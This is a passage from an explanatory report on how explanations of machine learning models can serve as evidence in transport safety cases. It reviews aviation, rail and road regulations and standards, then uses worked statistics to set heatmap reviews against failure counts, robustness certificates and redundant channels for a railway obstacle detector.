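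EASA (2026) published proposed Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper* on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules or knowledge. These additions concern techniques and levels of authority, not data types. In September, EASA (2026) still called Issue 03 a proposed issue and wrote that the level of explanation should fit "the safety and operational context".

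### A standard that is still a draft

EUROCAE and SAE have been working since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. At that time, the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from an earlier SAE ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

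The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. For aircraft equipment, it goes up to level C, the same limit as EASA's. For air traffic systems, the 2025 draft goes one grade higher than EASA initially accepts.

The draft from SAE International and EUROCAE concentrates on requirements, data and measured performance. The two organizations treat a finished model as software that is either correct and qualified or neither. Human factors are outside the draft's scope, so it won't specify what pilots and controllers need from an explanation. A separate report on human factors is also still a draft.

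*Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024), which discusses the planned standard, defines explainability as the extent to which humans can understand a model's behaviour, whereas EASA's definition concerns the information that people receive. A short rule list, for example, would do well under the first definition without a separate explanation, but under EASA's it would still have to reach the right person at the right time.

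The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It is a plan for developing assurance methods and has no equivalent of EASA's 19 objectives. Its main distinction is between AI that has finished learning and AI that keeps learning in service.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it properly (Article 13). The instructions must describe any features that provide information to help explain the output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interpret its output correctly, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop the system.

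Neither article names an explanation method or distinguishes between data types. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) argues that useful general criteria are hard to write because high-risk systems use so many techniques for so many purposes. It proposes defining the main categories of information that providers must supply.

Articles 13 and 14 don't apply directly to most transport products. Aircraft, trains and road vehicles have their own EU product laws, and Article 2 of the Act leaves them to those laws. When the EU writes new rules under those laws, it has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. Article 108 requires this for aviation, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that many railway applications count as high-risk and therefore face strict transparency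 requirements. For products under EU rail law, those requirements would come through future rail rules. But a safety component used to manage road traffic can fall directly under the Act.

The application dates are not settled. A Council of the EU document from late 2025 gives 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027 for most of the high-risk rules, depending on the type of system. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Companies should check the latest consolidated text of the Act before relying on any of these dates.

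### Road, rail and general standards

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working camera can't pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such failures, and explanations can help find them. If the heatmaps for several missed pedestrians all highlight glare on a wet road, the engineers can test that condition. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Both standards are voluntary, and neither prescribes an explanation method.

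In rail, EN 50129 covers the safety case for signalling, but the hazard rates it uses are hard to apply to a learned model. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues conclude that existing laws and standards don't yet give clear guidelines for using AI in safety-critical rail applications. For now, they point to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. It divides the process into three stages that work for any type of data: acquiring data, learning from it and generating an output.

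The report also explains why some ordinary software checks, such as code coverage, don't work for AI. Code coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests have run. Processing a single photograph can run nearly all of a neural network's code, so coverage could be close to 100% after one test. The report recommends protective system designs, robust training and monitoring during operation. As a technical report, it can only inform. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still under development and can contain requirements because it is a technical specification.

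ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 6254, a voluntary specification devoted to explanations. It covers what developers, regulators and end users need from explanations, and how to evaluate them. It distinguishes visual, textual and example-based explanations by their form rather than by the type of input, so a chart that explains a decision made from tabular data counts as visual.

| Document | Status | What its scope or categories depend on |
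|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Binding law, but indirect for most transport products | Level of risk |
| EASA *Concept Paper*, Issue 02 | Published guidance | AI level and criticality, with example methods for images |
| NPA 2025-07 | Draft rules | The system's authority and effect on safety |
| *Concept Paper*, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | AI level and technique |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft standard | Type of learning and assurance level |
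| FAA roadmap | Published plan | Whether learning continues in service |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | Vehicle functions that depend on complex sensors |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Use of AI in road vehicles |
| EN 50129 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Signalling function and safety integrity level |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published report | Stage of the AI process |
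| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft specification | Use of AI in safety functions |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Voluntary specification | Audience and form of explanation |

None of these documents uses images, signals and tables as its main categories. ISO 21448 comes close because it concentrates on complex sensors, and EASA comes close through its examples. An applicant with a points monitor or a maintenance table would therefore have to justify its own choice of input parts, baseline and tests, and the certifier would have few precedents for judging those choices.

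## What explanations can prove in a safety case

An applicant would make that justification in the safety case. Engineers often draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols. The main claim goes in a rectangle at the top. Below it, a strategy shows how smaller claims together support the main one, and each branch ends in a circle that refers to evidence, such as a test report. Other symbols record context and assumptions, and a diamond marks a claim that still needs support.

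For the obstacle camera, the main claim might be that the detector misses an obstacle less than once in ten million operating hours on a particular line in daylight. One supporting claim could be that the detector doesn't rely on shortcuts, and heatmaps are evidence for that. Another could be that it finds people at braking distance often enough. Heatmaps provide almost no evidence for this second claim, because supporting it requires counting how often the detector finds people at that distance and how often it misses them.

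### When an explanation counts as evidence

An explanation used in a safety case needs its own branch of the argument, because a false or unreadable explanation cannot support any claim. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a reusable argument for this branch. The applicant has to show that the explanation method suits its purpose and is faithful enough to the model, that the explanation reaches the right people at the right time and place, and that they can understand its format.

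Ward and Habli's example is a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease with two neural networks. One turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and the other uses the map to suggest a diagnosis. Clinicians work in the same two steps, so they can check the map before considering the diagnosis. Ward and Habli call this explanation faithful by definition, because the map is part of the system's logic. But the map doesn't show why the first network drew it that way, or which part of it the second network used. An obstacle camera that outlines the track and then searches inside the outline would have the same strength and limitation.

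*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives explanations a smaller role. Its method, developed at the University of York like the pattern above, starts with the system's hazards and continues through requirements, data, training and testing to deployment. The safety requirements must always cover performance and robustness, but they cover interpretability only if the applicant can link it to a safety outcome. They could therefore include an explanation that a dispatcher needs to decide whether to stop a train, but not one that only makes the dispatcher more comfortable with the system.

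### A worked case from intensive care

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) presents part of a safety argument for a network that predicts whether a patient can come off a ventilator within the hour. Removing the breathing tube too early may mean reinserting it urgently, while leaving it in too long risks pneumonia. The network reads 25 inputs, such as heart rate and ventilator settings, so it is more like a maintenance model than one that reads camera images.

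They first used explanations to check the training data. Some patients had needed the tube again within 48 hours, and their records might have taught the network to remove tubes too early. An influence function estimates how much a training case z affects the error on a test case, without retraining:

influence = −∇L(test case)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

Here L is the error, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the network's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. A positive result means giving z more weight would increase the error on the test case.

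Jia and colleagues trained one network with the doubtful patients and one without, then picked a test patient for whom only the second network was right. Three of the 15 training cases most harmful to that prediction were doubtful patients, and the most influential doubtful patients harmed the prediction more than they helped it. The researchers therefore left out the whole group. The method is a sensible way to decide which records to examine, but this result depends on one test patient. A patient for whom only the first network was right might have favoured keeping the group.

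DeepLIFT scores, averaged over the dataset, were used to support the claim that the network used sound reasons. The patient's level of sedation scored highest, followed by the oxygen supply and three ventilator readings or settings, while age, gender and ethnicity scored close to zero. These results agreed with clinicians' judgement and a published checklist. However, the scores were calculated against a baseline that set every input to its lowest value in the dataset. Probably no patient has ever had that combination of values, and a different baseline might have changed the ranking.

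They also searched for counterfactuals and found that at least five inputs had to change before the prediction for one patient switched. They counted this as robustness for that patient only and marked that branch of the safety argument as unfinished. Even for that patient, the search could have missed a smaller change. They conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but can't assure safety by themselves, and warn that their evidence wouldn't justify using the network on patients.

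Later work from York covers more of the system around the model. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) addresses the safety of the whole system. It combines AMLAS with York's methods for complex environments and for ethics, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a prostate cancer system whose use revealed hazards its designers hadn't identified. In one, the system correctly gave a positive result but marked too little of the tissue on its map. A doctor who relied on that map could underestimate the cancer, so the output that helps people check a model needs its own hazard analysis.

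*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) finds that existing health frameworks provide no consistent way to include transparency in the safety case or the hazard log.

### "The explanations look right, so the model is safe"

Suppose a reviewer looks through 300 of the obstacle camera's heatmaps, finds nothing odd and concludes that the detector is safe. The conclusion follows only if four things are true.

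**The explanations are faithful.** Ward and Habli cite research in which explanations could mislead users even when they closely matched a model's outputs, partly because very different explanations can match equally well. The applicant therefore needs test results for its own explanation method on its own detector. Jia and colleagues say developers should produce new explanations whenever they update the model.

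**The reviewed cases are representative.** If the developers chose the clearest pictures, the review covers only clear pictures. A random sample can also contain too few of the cases that matter. If nine of the 300 pictures show the line at dusk and all nine look fine, up to 28% of decisions at dusk could still rest on a bad reason, at 95% confidence.

**The reviewer can recognise a bad reason.** A heatmap centred on a source tag is easy to notice, but few people would question one that covers a person and the pale ballast around them. In the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, people who saw heatmaps and knew about possible shortcuts still rated the faulty model 3 out of 5. An applicant can test the reviewer by secretly mixing in explanations from a copy of the detector with a planted shortcut. If the reviewer catches all 20 planted cases, the true detection rate for shortcuts of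 that kind is at least 86%, again at 95% confidence. Shortcuts that nobody thought of planting may be harder to spot.

The step from sound reasons to a low failure rate is the weakest in the argument, because a model can rely on the right features and still give the wrong answer. The envelope rule for bearings uses exactly the frequencies that physics predicts, yet it missed a quarter of the genuine damage in tests by Decker and colleagues. A detector might likewise rely only on people's outlines and still miss most people at 300 metres, where an outline is a few pixels high.

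An explanation that exposes a flaw in a model is much stronger evidence than one that looks reasonable. If a heatmap highlights the track ballast, and editing the ballast makes the detector report an obstacle that isn't there, then the claim that the detector doesn't rely on ballast is false, however many other heatmaps look reasonable.

### What 300 clean cases are worth

If a share p of all cases had a bad reason, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 would be

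(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If 1% of a system's decisions were made for bad reasons, a reviewer who catches every bad reason would have a 4.9% chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 cases. A clean review of 300 cases therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the share is below about 1%. For any large sample in which the reviewer finds no bad reasons, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. If the reviewer catches only half of the bad reasons, the limit for 300 cases doubles to about 2%.

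The camera makes 108,000 decisions an hour, so a limit of 1% would allow 1,080 badly reasoned ones every hour. Even for a model that made one decision an hour, the limit would allow 0.01 per hour, a million times the ceiling of 0.00000001 dangerous failures per hour for safety integrity level 4. Lowering the limit that far would take 300 million clean cases, or 570 years of continuous review at one minute per case.

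These figures also don't measure how often the model fails, because it can give the right answer for a bad reason or the wrong answer for a good one. To estimate a failure rate, the railway has to test for failures directly.

### Counting failures

Statistical testing avoids the need for faithful explanations and perceptive reviewers, though the test cases still have to be representative. For an obstacle detector, the useful number is how often it misses an obstacle that is present. Suppose a train meets an obstacle once in 1,000 hours, and the detector finds all of 300 independent test obstacles. It could still miss up to 1% of them, which gives

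0.001 obstacles per hour × 0.01 missed = 0.00001 misses per hour

This is at the least strict limit of level 1. Reaching the limit of level 3 would take 30,000 obstacles detected without a miss, and level 4 would take 300,000. Consecutive frames of the same cow count as one obstacle.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) aim for a more efficient test. They divide the pictures that a network recognises as obstacles into groups. Two pictures belong to the same group if one can change gradually into the other without the network's output changing at any point. Testers then select obstacle pictures at random until every known group has appeared at least once. If many pictures fit no group, the developers retrain the network and start again.

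This is the coupon collector's problem. With 100 equally common groups, seeing them all takes 519 pictures on average. If one group accounts for one picture in 10,000, seeing them all takes at least 10,000 pictures on average. The result still depends on the picture collection, because a kind of obstacle missing from it will never appear in the test.

### Robustness certificates

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee about one input. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues define a certificate c for an input x as follows:

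for every disturbance δ smaller than c, f(x + δ) = f(x)

where f(x) is the model's output. One way to get a certificate is to limit how steeply the model's score can change. In the toy points model from earlier, today's alarm score is 1 and the alarm sounds above 0.65. For changes of up to 0.4 in total, the score changes by at most 0.94 times the size of the change. Silencing the alarm therefore takes a change of at least 0.35 / 0.94, or 0.37. The counterfactual search found a change of 0.43 that was enough. The smallest change that silences the alarm must lie between the two.

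The practical value of a certificate depends on the data. Suppose one guarantees that no error under 0.2 amps in any reading can silence a particular points alarm. If the sensor is accurate to 0.1 amps, ordinary sensor error can't silence it.

A useful certificate is harder to obtain for images. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If each runs from 0 to 1 and the certificate covers a straight-line distance of 0.5, it covers a uniform darkening of only 0.0013 per value, a third of the smallest step that an ordinary digital image can record. Hawkins and colleagues similarly point out that a guarantee against tiny pixel changes is little evidence of how the network performs in heavy rain.

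A certificate also doesn't show that the output is right. A detector that misses a person can be certified to miss that person under every small disturbance. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest using c more modestly during operation, to trigger a slower check or call in a human when its value is low.

### Backups and limits on operation

Gleirscher and colleagues concluded from published performance data that a single learned channel couldn't reach level 3, so they pair a neural network with a conventional image-processing program. If either reports an obstacle, the system treats it as real. Three such pairs feed a final vote, and if they don't all agree, the system takes the safe option. Under their assumptions, the rate of missed obstacles is below 10⁻⁷ per hour for freight trains that use only cameras and travel at up to 120 km/h.

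The crucial assumption is that the channels fail independently. If two channels each miss 1% of obstacles and their misses are unrelated, both miss one obstacle in 10,000. But if 5% of obstacles appear in fog, and each channel misses 15% of those and 0.26% of the rest, both miss about one in 880, even though each still misses about 1% overall. Gleirscher and colleagues include a statistical test for independence for this reason. Explanations could also help here, because two networks whose heatmaps highlight the same stretch of ballast are likely to share a weakness.

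A monitor for the operational design domain can also reduce the problem by stopping or slowing the train when conditions fall outside the specified limits. If it makes the train safe in 90% of the foggy cases above, the share of obstacles that both channels miss and the monitor doesn't protect against falls to about one in 8,400. Paterson and colleagues expect the surrounding system to switch to another component or operating mode when monitoring shows that the model no longer meets its requirements. The applicant must also test the monitor and the switchover.

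### Three railway functions, three sets of evidence

Rail has no standard certification route for deep learning, as Bouketta and colleagues observe, so a railway would have to build its own safety argument. The German research project safe.trAIn set out to write one for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train, according to *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023). *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies a method to one component of that train, a network that marks each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. The method sets the absence of a known AI weakness as a goal, divides that goal into requirements that engineers can verify, and attaches evidence to each requirement.

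The same approach could produce the following evidence for the imaginary railway.

| Claim | Obstacle camera | Points monitor | Inspection list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data match real conditions | Pictures sorted by distance, light and weather | Recordings from each machine type, direction and season | Records checked for missing repairs and changed codes |
| The model uses sound reasons | Grouped heatmaps, then edited scenes | Scored windows for faults of known size and timing | Rules or curves that engineers can read |
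| Misses are rare enough | Obstacle trials, counted by distance | Faults created on a test bench | Random inspections of low-ranked components |
| Small disturbances don't matter | Tests in real rain and glare | Certificates in amps | Direct trials of nearby values |
| The system detects unfamiliar inputs | Monitor for visibility and brightness | Check on the order and duration of each stage | Check for impossible or rare combinations |
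| Something else catches a miss | A second, different channel | The interlocking's own check on the points | A maximum interval between inspections |

The camera's safety case depends mainly on counted misses and the second channel. Explanations help engineers find shortcuts in the detector before the trials begin, but heatmaps would not persuade a careful certifier that it performs well enough at 300 metres.

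Explanations can support more of the argument for the points monitor, because engineers can test them on faults with known timing. Data from ordinary service also provide some of the evidence. The 178 confirmed alarms in the metro trial by Ci and colleagues show, with 95% confidence, that no more than 1.7% of such alarms are false.

Engineers may be able to read the whole model behind the inspection list. They can also make better use of the 300-case calculation by inspecting 300 components chosen at random from the bottom of the list. If none is faulty, at most about 1% of the low-ranked components are. This is the same figure as in the heatmap review, but here it applies to the components themselves.

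### How much explanation is enough

One view is that no learned model should get safety approval without an explanation. Jia and colleagues give the best argument for this. Nobody can write down everything that makes a patient ready to come off a ventilator, or everything that counts as an obstacle, so testers have no complete specification to compare the model with. Explanations let experts judge the model's reasons directly. They can also reveal a shortcut that accuracy figures would not show because it works equally well in the training and test data. Wiggerthale and Reich propose a framework of reliability, validation and verification for using explanations in this way, though nobody had tried it in real use when they published it.

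The argument is persuasive for development but too strong as a rule for approval, because with an independent checker like CLEARSY's, safety doesn't depend on why the network produced an output.

AMLAS treats explanation as useful but secondary, and the obstacle detection study by Gleirscher and colleagues goes further by not explaining outputs in any of its five steps. The argument for this view is that failures harm passengers, so the evidence should measure failures. But estimated failure rates depend on the assumptions that the pictures are representative and the channels are independent. Explanations are one of the few ways to discover that an assumption is wrong before an accident happens.

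On the strictest view, only interpretable models are acceptable. Jia and colleagues quote Cynthia Rudin's argument that explanations of a black box "must be wrong", because a completely faithful one could replace the model. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues add that engineers and auditors can fully understand a simple model. With an interpretable model, the safety case no longer needs two of the four premises, because there is no separate explanation that might be unfaithful and reviewers can read the whole model instead of sampling its decisions. Reviewers still have to recognise bad rules, and even a sensible rule can fail too often.

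Performance can matter more than readability. In the ventilator study, the network ranked a randomly chosen pair of patients, one ready and one not, in the wrong order 7.7% of the time, compared with 17.3% for logistic regression. Jia and colleagues prefer an interpretable model when it performs about as well, but logistic regression did not. A railway could easily find that a readable model performs about as well for its inspection list, and should then use that model.
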